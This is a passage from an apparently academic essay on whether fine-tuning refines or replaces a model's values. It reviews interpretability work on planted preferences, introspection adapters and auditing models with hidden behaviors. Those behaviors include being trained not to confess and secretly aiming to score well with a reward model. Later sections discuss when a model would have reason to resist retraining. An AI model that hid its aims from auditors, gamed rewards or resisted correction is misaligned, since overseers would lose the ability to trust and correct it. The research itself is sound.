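To find what had changed inside the network, the researchers then removed the fine-tuning from successive layers and checked when the planted preferences disappeared. They could do this because fine-tuning had stored its changes in small add-ons to each of the 64 layers. The removals affected the model from step 3,000 five or six layers earlier than the model from step 1,000. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that accurate reports appear once the preferences are early enough in the network for its existing language machinery to use them. Freezing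 the later layers gave a similar result. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on all 40 layers could not report its preferences accurately, but it did much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

The researchers also built 32 pairs of models in which both models chose well for the same character, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. When the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task, the accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect on the other task.

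This suggests that an accurate report tends to share a cause with the choice it describes, which is close to Šekrst's condition that a statement should depend on the state it describes. The similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so the test can't determine whether a single model's reports are accurate. The test doesn't require anyone to check what a report says, so in principle it could apply to reports that nobody can verify. But the only evidence that it works comes from models whose preferences the researchers knew, and Atkinson and colleagues say that no internal measure can be validated without some setting where the preferences are known.

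### Introspection adapters

An *introspection adapter* is a single add-on that makes many different fine-tuned models describe what their training changed. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviors, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling, in hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the adapter to make each copy describe its own planted behavior. A final round of training favored accurate descriptions over invented ones.

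AuditBench is a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviors and extra training not to confess them. In a test on these models, an AI investigator using the adapter included the right behavior among its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

The adapter did much worse on behavior the starting model already had. When Shenoy and colleagues planted a behavior after training the adapter, the model reported it 22% to 26% of the time. It reported behavior the starting model already had only 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 0% without an adapter. A tool that mostly detects new behavior could make training look like replacement because it misses what stayed the same.

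The adapter also had trouble identifying underlying aims. One test model had 52 known behaviors that all served the hidden aim of scoring well with a reward model. The model disclosed 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never disclosed the aim. A similar tool might show that the candid assistant objects to risky plans and comforts grieving users, without revealing whether a single concern for users explains both behaviors. The adapter also tends to report behaviors from its own training set that the model doesn't have, especially when attached to the original model.

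Ordinary fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior unintentionally. Yoshida and colleagues trained a modified introspection adapter, an add-on, to report safety changes and tested it on models whose makers had not necessarily had safety in mind. They compared it with a standard adapter. On Qwen models not used to train either adapter, the standard one was almost as accurate as the modified one. When the safety topics were also absent from training, the standard adapter's accuracy fell to 47.0%, well below the modified adapter's and slightly worse than always giving the most common answer.

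A simple classifier trained on the same internal activity was competitive with both adapters, and beat them on new topics in familiar models. Unlike the classifier, the adapters can describe a change in words, and their descriptions were better than those of unaided models in every setting. All these results are about compliance with harmful requests, and compliance can change for reasons unrelated to values.

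### Whether reports keep up with behavior

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that when a model keeps changing after it is trained to describe itself, its descriptions do not always go out of date. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, recorded how removing the hint changed its answer, and trained the model to predict this effect. The training labels always described the original model, and a penalty kept the model's behavior close to the original.

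Its behavior still drifted somewhat. On new questions where the old and current behavior called for different predictions, the model's predictions matched its current behavior 79% of the time. The figure was 82% on judging whether a user had behaved badly and 63% on refusing requests. Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*. The coupling persisted when they also trained the model on other material, including warm, empathetic dialogue that makes models more sycophantic.

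Coupling has limits. Without the penalty, the model's predictions fitted its original behavior better than its current behavior. In another experiment, which varied how many labels matched the model's current behavior, coupling appeared only when at least about 70% did. Coupling still occurred when the labels came from a Llama model instead of Qwen itself, even though the two models' labels agreed only 53% of the time.

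These experiments measure sycophancy and refusal. If values show the same coupling, developers could use self-reports to monitor a model as it changes, but those reports would be less useful as evidence about its past. The labels in this study recorded how the original model behaved, and the trained model departed from them as its behavior changed. Similarly, if the assistant's description of itself changes to match its new candor, the description may no longer show that the assistant used to flatter people.

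### Why planted values can be unusually easy to find

A measure that recovers planted values may still fail on values that came from ordinary training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms, including one trained to love cats. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on web text unrelated to the training and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few tokens. Translating this difference into words often revealed the subject of the training. For the cat model, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

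An AI investigator with this information and five questions identified the general purpose of the training for 30 of the 33 models (91%). Without the information, an investigator with 50 questions identified it for 39%. The traces seem to be a form of overfitting, in which the network learns to represent the subject of its training even when processing unrelated text. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. A method could therefore perform very well on model organisms by detecting a side effect that ordinary training doesn't have.

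Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found this remedy less reliable. They planted three dispositions, including a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same disposition showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using one detection tool, mixing in unrelated data made the disposition substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The tool's average accuracy was 41.1% for models trained directly and 16.3% for models trained on the answers of another model with a planted disposition.

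Planting can also damage a model in ways that make its disposition harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared 19 of these Italian-food, cake-baking and submarine models. One tool that translates internal activity into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation .76). They recommend checking that a planted model shows the intended behavior, keeps its other abilities, and doesn't differ from the original in obvious and unrealistic ways.

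A particular problem is that planting values may damage a model's preferences. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports that almost every planted model tested had much less decisive preferences than the model it was made from, even when it did well on standard benchmarks. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found a similar drop in decisiveness after training meant to install values, while general knowledge hardly changed. If planting leaves a model less decisive, further training could make its preferences more definite just by repairing the damage, and the definition based on filling gaps would count that as refinement.

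### What planting establishes

Researchers who plant a value know what they trained for and can test how the model behaves, but the two can differ. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tried to train a model to put every final answer in a box. After training on boxed answers to math problems, it boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each training answer also stated that the model always puts its final answer in a box, the rate was 94.5%. Boxing answers is a formatting habit, but a planted value could also be much narrower than its trainers intended.

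So if a measure fails to find a planted value, the training may have failed to plant it. For example, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to favor users, but their method showed it siding slightly with the grader. Even before they changed its beliefs, the model said on 12% of questions that it was working for the grader or for OpenAI's leadership.

Neither the trainers' aim nor the resulting behavior shows what the model valued before the planting, or whether those values survived. Plunkett and colleagues think that where a model's choices departed from the planted weights, its earlier common-sense preferences may have been influencing them. For example, if Macbeth's planted dislike of large condos is weaker than intended, an ordinary liking for space may still be affecting the model's choices. We therefore still have to ask whether planting refined the model's old preferences, replaced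 them or taught it a new role, which is the question planting was supposed to help answer.

### A two-stage test

Planting a value can still provide a known starting point for *later* training, but none of these studies tests whether a measure can distinguish refining that value from replacing it. The design below is a proposed test.

In the first stage, researchers plant value A in many copies of a model. Suppose A is concern for users' savings, so that a copy objects to any business plan that puts the user's savings at risk and encourages any other plan. The researchers confirm that the copies do this on new plans, check the copies for damage, and make sure that they have no settled tendency when users ask about home loans.

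In the second stage, they randomly assign each copy to one of two kinds of training. Both use the same requests about business plans and home loans, many of which quote an expert's opinion. The *refining* examples extend A to loans by objecting whenever savings are at risk. The *replacing* examples object whenever the expert has doubts, whatever happens to the savings. The researchers state in advance what each kind of copy must do with new business plans:

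| Business plan | Before stage two | After refining | After replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings at risk, expert has doubts | Objects | Objects | Objects |
| Savings at risk, expert approves | Objects | Objects | Encourages |
| Savings safe, expert has doubts | Encourages | Encourages | Objects |
| Savings safe, expert approves | Encourages | Encourages | Encourages |

They exclude any copy that doesn't follow its column, because its training didn't produce the intended change. They also train a control group of copies on unrelated material. This is necessary because de la Fuente and Conmy found that later harmless fine-tuning can erase a trained behavior while leaving the model's abilities intact. A value that fades in this way has been neither refined nor replaced.

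Separate teams then classify the copies using only choices, only internals or only self-reports, without knowing which training each copy received. Szablewski and colleagues describe an earlier blind auditing game in which teams identified a model's hidden objective. A team studying choices could easily find the answer by testing the copies on the two middle rows of the table, because the definition is itself about choices. Limiting that team to ordinary requests, in which experts usually worry about the same plans that threaten savings, would be more informative. Using the same requests in both kinds of training also prevents the teams from telling the copies apart by subject matter alone.

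If a coin toss decides the training for each of 40 copies, a team that only guesses has about a 2% chance of classifying 27 or more correctly. The results also give error rates directly. Suppose the self-report team answers "refined" for 18 of 20 refined copies and for 15 of 20 replaced ones. Its sensitivity is 90% but its specificity is 25%, so it does little better than guessing. The researchers could also test the assumption behind latent class analysis by checking whether different teams misclassify the same copies.

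### What success would validate

A team that classified every copy correctly would have shown that its measure distinguishes the two kinds of training as the researchers defined them, but not that the definition is right. Someone who judges refinement by the process of change could still object that both groups learned by imitating examples rather than by reasoning, so training overwrote the values of both. Someone who thinks the copies have a deeper value could say that the "replaced" ones always cared about users' interests and have now learned to trust experts about how to serve them.

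The researchers could repeat the test using either critic's preferred definition. For the process criterion, they might compare copies that reach a rule through their own reasoning with copies that imitate the same rule. A measure could pass one version of the test and fail the other. Passing both would show that it can detect two kinds of difference, but not which one should count as refinement.

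Even people who accept the original definition would need more evidence before applying the measure to the candid assistant. The test involves one narrow value, planted shortly before the training that changes it, whereas the assistant's wish to please may have developed gradually over several stages of training. Repeating the test with other values, base models and training methods would make the comparison more convincing, especially if the measure still worked on copies made by a method its designers had never seen. Even then, the assistant's own baseline would remain unknown, because nobody planted it.

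## Is there a fact to find, or only a convention to adopt?

Suppose researchers knew how the candid assistant would reply to any request before and after its fine-tuning, had a complete record of the activity inside both networks, and had both versions' answers to every question anyone thought to ask. They might still disagree about whether training refined the assistant's values or replaced them. Whether one of them must be wrong depends on what a value is, and philosophers have given several answers, mostly with human beings in mind.

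### Values as internal states

A realist holds that a model's values are internal states that cause its choices and exist whether or not anyone can detect them. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes the version of this view behind much current research. To find a desire, researchers look for an internal state that represents a situation and disposes the model to act in ways that would bring it about if the model's beliefs were true.

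A realist would therefore ask what caused the assistant's praise. Training refined the assistant's values if the praise came from a state representing the user's good, together with a belief that encouragement helps, and the same state now produces objections. Training replaced those values if the praise came from a state representing the user's approval and something else now produces the objections. One of these accounts could be true even if no existing tool can show which.

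Realists can point out that the tools are young and have improved. Friedman and Duede recount that an early classifier, built to detect from a network's activity whether a statement was true, was trained only on affirmative statements and failed on negated ones. Later work found that models seem to use two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that also depends on whether the statement is negated. After the first failure, one might have concluded that models have no general representation of truth. These studies concern truth, so applying their lesson to values assumes that models also represent goals in some form that better tools could find.

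Tools for finding goals are less developed. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses *propositional attitudes*, attitudes such as belief or desire toward a proposition. A model could believe that the user keeps their savings, want it to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and would act differently in each case. To train a classifier, researchers need examples with known answers. They have these for the position of pieces on a game board, but not for what a model wants.

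A failure to measure a model's values does not by itself show that there is no fact about them. If the developers had deleted the old assistant's weights, nobody could find out whether it would have stopped praising a plan that was harming the user, but the deletion would not change what was true of the model while it was running. To establish that there is no fact, one has to show that even complete evidence would leave the question open.

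Better access to the model's internals might not be enough, however. Friedman and Duede give the example of *acceptance*, which is treating something as true for practical purposes without necessarily believing it, as a defense lawyer might accept a client's innocence during a trial. Acceptance varies with the stakes, while belief should respond only to evidence. A classifier that finds a statement marked as "true" inside the network can't distinguish acceptance from belief, but observing the model in many different settings might. Similarly, the assistant could have adopted honesty as a rule for giving business advice without caring about it anywhere else.

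### Values as the best interpretation

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever values the best overall interpretation assigns to it. They do not look for a separate state behind the pattern of its behavior. Donald Davidson set out a program of "radical interpretation" in 1973, and David Lewis gave his own version a year later. Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man named Karl could work out what Karl believes, wants and means, whereas Davidson's interpreter could use only behavior. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" similarly involves treating a system as an agent with beliefs and goals in order to predict what it will do. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) state the core idea that a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals.

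People judge one another in much the same way, deciding that a friend is generous without inspecting her neurons. Interpretationism also offers a reply to the argument that any behavior fits any goal if the agent's planning is strange enough. On this view, an interpreter who describes the assistant as wanting to harm its users and always failing has broken one of the rules that give "wanting" its meaning, rather than found a rival hypothesis about the assistant's hidden states. Chalmers is not committed to interpretationism, but he makes the related point that acting in ways one believes will bring about what one wants is plausibly part of what it is to believe and desire.

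An interpretationist would judge accounts of the old assistant's values by how well they fit everything it was disposed to do, including what it would have done on learning that its praise had led someone to lose their savings. If it would have stopped giving such praise, "it cared about the user's good" fits its dispositions better than "it wanted to please". There would then be a fact about its values, but that fact would be about its whole pattern of dispositions.

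The pattern may be too irregular to support any interpretation. Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether a model could have genuine representations but behave too haphazardly to have beliefs or desires. Chalmers suggests treating unstable answers like what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person has no definite belief but may have beliefs relative to a context. The old assistant might have valued the user's good when answering medical questions and the user's approval when discussing business plans, with no fact about which it valued overall.

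It can also be unclear *whose* values an interpretation describes. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says a system has a "quasi-desire" for something if its behavior allows us to interpret it as desiring that thing. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the term useful but notes that the definition is purely stipulative, as Chalmers admits. The definition therefore leaves open whether models have real desires.

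Chalmers argues that quasi-desires belong to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the model in the abstract. If so, we could compare values before and after fine-tuning, but no single entity would have held both sets or had its values refined. Saying that the assistant's values changed would be like saying that a school's pupils have become more polite over 20 years, when the pupils are different children. *The Artificial Self* likewise warns that human concepts such as self and identity often fit AI systems badly.

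### Several interpretations and no fact

W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that two manuals for translating a foreign language could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still give conflicting translations. He concluded that there is no fact about which manual is correct, a stronger claim than saying that translators could never find out.

For the argument to apply to the assistant, two accounts must fit all the evidence, including what the assistant would have done in situations that never arose. Suppose that when the old assistant learned its praise was harming users, it became candid about half the time. On one account, it cared about users but was bad at acting on what it had learned. On the other, it wanted to please and sometimes guessed that a worried user would welcome candor. If both accounts can be adjusted equally reasonably to fit each new observation, someone who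 agrees with Quine would say there is no fact about which of the two values the assistant had. The fine-tuning would count as refinement on the first account and replacement on the second.

Quine considered only behavior, and we might hope that a network's internals would settle what behavior leaves open. Chalmers observes that theories based on how a system *uses* a state often leave many indeterminacies, so philosophers increasingly combine them with theories based on the *information* the state carries. Researchers can examine both use and information much more thoroughly in a language model than in a brain.

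But internal evidence needs interpretation too. Researchers often explain a network by matching it to a simpler algorithm, using an *alignment map* to translate the network's activity into the algorithm's intermediate steps. To test the match, they copy the activity for one step from one input to another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be. In one experiment, an algorithm for a grammatical task was matched with 100% accuracy to untrained language models with random weights.

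The problem does not arise if researchers allow only linear maps. A realist could defend this restriction as a discovery about how networks work. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model carrying a causal variable in non-linear form, though small networks trained to repeat sequences seem to use such forms. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks encode some concepts non-linearly, so the restriction could also lead researchers to miss concepts that are really there.

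More than one explanation can fit even a tiny network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first input is true and the second false, or the reverse. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms, and each matched the network perfectly in several places.

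These studies concern logic and grammar. Applying them to values assumes that rival accounts of a model's values relate to its network in the same way that rival algorithms do. The studies also show only that current criteria fail to pick out one explanation, which a realist would take as a reason to look for stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues discuss that response but also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. It might be enough that it predicts what the network does or helps people control it.

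### A line drawn for a purpose

A conventionalist can grant that the old and new values are definite and still deny that there is a fact about whether one refined the other. Suppose a realist measures both completely and finds that the old assistant gave a weight of 6 to the user's approval and 4 to the user's good, and that the new one gives them 3 and 7. The same two concerns remain, which suggests refinement, but their order has reversed, which suggests replacement. Further measurement of the assistant would not settle which it was, because nothing about the assistant remains unknown.

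The earlier difficulties with thresholds and with choosing between content, process and endorsement support the conventionalist view. Chalmers argues that several notions are close to belief, and that disputes about which one is *really* belief are at least partly verbal. A conventionalist would extend this argument to the phrase "the same value".

Conventions need not be arbitrary. A city might have good reasons to count a rebuilt house as a renovation under its heritage rules and as new construction under its fire code. It can apply both rules without discovering what the house "really" is, though it still needs to know facts such as which walls are still standing.

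### Thermometers without a standard

Scientists once had a similar problem with temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes, on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, give these readings in degrees Celsius for thermometers filled with different liquids:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because those points, the freezing and boiling points of water, define the scale. Dividing the space between them into equal degrees assumes that the liquid expands evenly as it warms, which can't be true of all three. To check whether it's true of mercury, we would need to know the true temperature at each point, and for that we would need a thermometer we already trusted. Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement*. We need a law to infer a hidden quantity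 from a visible one, but we can't test that law without already knowing the hidden quantity.

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to create a standard for thermometers by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water. When he calculated that a mixture should be at 40 degrees, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2, so he favored mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were warmer than De Luc thought, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. De Luc's standard therefore depended on a theory of heat that nobody had yet established.

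Chang describes four attitudes to this situation, each of which has a counterpart for values.

| Attitude | Thermometers | Tests of values |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalism | Each type defines its own quantity | Chosen, represented and reported values are different things |
| Simple conventionalism | Any type can serve as the standard | Researchers can choose any test as the standard |
| Sophisticated conventionalism | The standard should be the type that gives the simplest laws | The standard should be the test that gives the simplest account of how training changes models |
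| Realism | Temperature exists independently, so only one type can be right | Values exist independently, so tests that conflict can't all be right |

### Regnault's test

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed much less theory. If a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must at least agree. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. Regnault adopted air as his standard for temperatures above 100 degrees.

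The test relies on what Chang calls the *principle of single value*, the assumption that if a quantity is real, one object can't have two different amounts of it at once. The test would have been inconclusive if two types of thermometer had each been consistent but disagreed with each other, or if every type had failed.

Researchers can apply the test to measures of values, but they have to vary how they build the measure, as Regnault varied the glass, and not just give a model the same questionnaire twice. Contreras's self-report scales gave nearly identical results when repeated, but models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on scenarios about the same tendencies. Self-reports therefore failed the test, as mercury thermometers did. Choice tests did better in the study by Trhlik and colleagues, where the order of outcomes stayed broadly the same across writing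 tasks, although the exchange rates between outcomes did not. Even a measure that passed might be tracking a stable habit rather than a value.

### Theory and instrument correcting each other

Regnault's own apparatus contained a less accurate instrument, a mercury thermometer, which he used to correct for air in the thin connecting tubes. Chang argues that this was acceptable because the tubes held little air and mercury's errors were small at those temperatures.

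Chang calls the larger process *epistemic iteration*. People first trusted instruments because the readings roughly agreed with how hot or cold things felt, and then used the instruments to correct those feelings. Caves, for example, feel cooler in summer than in winter but are actually warmer. Luchetti explains in *From successful measurement to the birth of a law* that, on Chang's account, instruments often improve with little help from theory until theory advances enough to justify them. For temperature, this took more than a century. In the mid-nineteenth century, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature using the heat exchanged by an ideal engine, so that the definition no longer depended on any particular liquid or gas.

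The reasoning is circular, but Tal's (2013) *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* explains why Chang and others do not consider the circle vicious. Scientists worked out at the same time what temperature is and what counts as measuring it, and each answer improved the other. The choice of air as a standard rested on detailed experiments, not just convenience. Tal uses this history against a simple conventionalism such as Ernst Mach's view that there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until people choose a standard.

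### The realist reply

Some philosophers draw an antirealist conclusion from the history of temperature measurement. Scientists could compare a reading only with other readings, never with temperature itself, and had to make choices at every step. They may therefore have created the numerical structure of temperature by measuring it.

A realist can reply that this confuses what exists with what we can check. Many choices in measuring temperature were conventional, such as whether to use Celsius or Fahrenheit, but that doesn't mean temperature had no structure before anyone chose a scale. Realism also explains why agreement between methods matters. If several methods measure one real quantity, their results should converge, and if they don't, at least one assumption must be wrong. Someone who denies that the quantity exists needs another explanation of why some attempts at measurement succeed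 and others fail.

Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, develops this reply using Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Physicists calculated it from the jittering of particles in a liquid, the charge of the electron, the radiation of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. These methods relied on different theories but gave similar values, and by 2014 physicists knew the constant to at least nine significant figures. Isaac argues that people can't produce such agreement by adjusting their concepts, because the distances between numbers are fixed in advance, and that the results can converge only if the world is stable in the relevant respects.

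Researchers have much more freedom in drawing categories than in measuring quantities. When astronomers argued about whether Pluto was a planet, they could redraw the boundary either way. Isaac therefore excludes sorting things into categories from his definition of measurement. "Refinement" and "replacement" are categories, so his argument does not support realism about the line between them, though it does support realism about quantities that researchers can measure repeatedly and in different ways. Those might one day include how strongly a model's choices depend on a user's savings.

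### Where the comparison fails

Thermometers disagreed much less than tests of values do. All three liquids in the table rise together, so the dispute was mostly about how to space the degrees. Tests of values can disagree even about which of two models has more of a trait. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as less guarded than average, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

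Thermometer makers also had freezing and boiling water as fixed points. These took work to establish, since the boiling temperature varied with the vessel, but careful experimenters could reproduce them. Models with planted values could serve as fixed points for tests of values if researchers learned to plant values without damaging the model in other ways.

The principle of single value may not hold either. A model may have different preferences when it writes an essay and when it gives advice, whereas a cup of water has only one temperature at a time. Describing the situation more precisely could restore the principle, but the model would then have a separate value for every context. If its preferences had nothing in common across contexts, the model would hardly have a *lasting* tendency.

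The most important difference is that physicists eventually developed a theory connecting temperature to heat, work and pressure through stable laws. No comparable theory connects a model's choices, representations and self-reports, and there may never be one. Tal doubts that gradual correction can settle even what questionnaires about human well-being measure, partly because ethical considerations help determine what they ought to measure. Ethical considerations also help determine what a measure of refinement ought to measure, if part of the question is whether a change was acceptable.

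None of this proves that there is no fact to find. De Luc had no unifying theory in 1772 either, and concluding then that temperature was only a convention would have been premature. Chalmers expects the project of reading an AI system's beliefs and goals from its internals to take decades. Further measurement can also undermine a concept, as when "social intelligence" did not behave like a separate trait in Thorndike's data.

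### What a convention leaves fixed

Relabeling a change in a model's values does not alter the change. Suppose one company calls the candid assistant "refined" and another calls it "replaced". Their disagreement is only about the word if they agree that the assistant flatters grieving users and make the same predictions about how often it objects to bad plans and how much its advice changes when researchers alter its representation of user welfare.

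To check whether a dispute is verbal, both sides can stop using "refined" and "replaced" and state what they expect to observe. If one side expects that the old assistant would have stopped praising plans once it learned of the harm, and the other side does not, testing a saved copy of that assistant could show who is right. If they agree about everything the assistant would do and everything inside it but still want different labels, they need to say what the label is for.

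A convention also has to fit the facts it classifies. Under any reasonable convention, a model has not kept a strong preference that training reversed in every context. But some supposedly fixed facts depend on an earlier choice of method. The proof by Sutter and colleagues shows that a statement about what the network uses in a decision means little unless researchers also say which alignment maps they allowed.

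### Choosing a definition for a purpose

People want to distinguish refinement from replacement for different reasons, and each reason favors a different definition.

| Purpose | A suitable test of the change |
|---|---|
| Predicting behavior | Do the old model's choices still predict the new model's in situations the training did not cover? |
| Judging whether the agent has reason to resist | Does the new model serve the old model's values at least as well as the old model did? |
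| Judging legitimacy | Did the change come about in an acceptable way, with the approval of those entitled to give it? |

Developers who only want to predict a model's behavior can define "refinement" and "replacement" in whatever way suits that purpose. Suppose a new assistant's replies match the old one's on 94% of medical questions but only 31% of business plans. The developers can rely on much of what they learned from testing the old assistant on medical questions, but they need to test the new one on business plans. They can call this refinement in one area and replacement in the other, or use neither word. If their definition leads to bad predictions, they can change it.

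Whether the old assistant had reason to resist training depends on what it valued. Suppose candid advice is worth +2 for the user's finances and −1 for the user's enjoyment of the conversation, while praise is worth −1 for finances and +2 for enjoyment. If the old assistant gave finances a weight of 3 and enjoyment a weight of 1, candor scores 3 × 2 − 1 = 5 and praise scores −3 + 2 = −1, so training it to be candid improved it by its own standards. If the weights were 1 and 3, candor scores 2 − 3 = −1 and praise scores −1 + 6 = 5, so it had a reason to resist.

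Developers can't settle this by choosing a convention, because their choice of words does not change the weights. Suppose two interpretations of the assistant before training fit equally well, but it had a reason to resist the training only under the first. Calling the training "refinement" would not make the second interpretation correct, so a developer worried about resistance should plan for both.

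Whether a model *will* resist is a separate question, and may depend on how the model itself distinguishes refining its values from replacing them, as Hao and Ho's experiment suggests. Chalmers's quasi-desires are enough to predict whether it will resist. They do not show that frustrating the model's desires would wrong it, because that depends on whether the model matters morally. Chalmers notes that few people think current systems do, but he considers it entirely possible that later ones will.

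If quasi-desires belong to a single conversation, the entity in that conversation could still have a reason to object to the developers retraining the model, even though the conversation will end either way. For example, if it values users' welfare, it has a reason to care how later assistants treat them.

A convention can settle some details about legitimacy, but not the main question. Many countries treat people as adults at 18, an age chosen partly by convention, but the reasons for protecting children don't depend on convention. A company or government could similarly decide who must approve a change to a model's values and what records the developers must keep. But if a company defined a legitimate change as any change it had approved, users could still reasonably ask whether it should have approved the change.

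Whether a change in values is legitimate is also a separate question from whether it is a refinement. If the assistant originally wanted only to please, replacing that wish with honesty could be legitimate. Training it to flatter people more skillfully would refine its values, but its users would have good reason to object.
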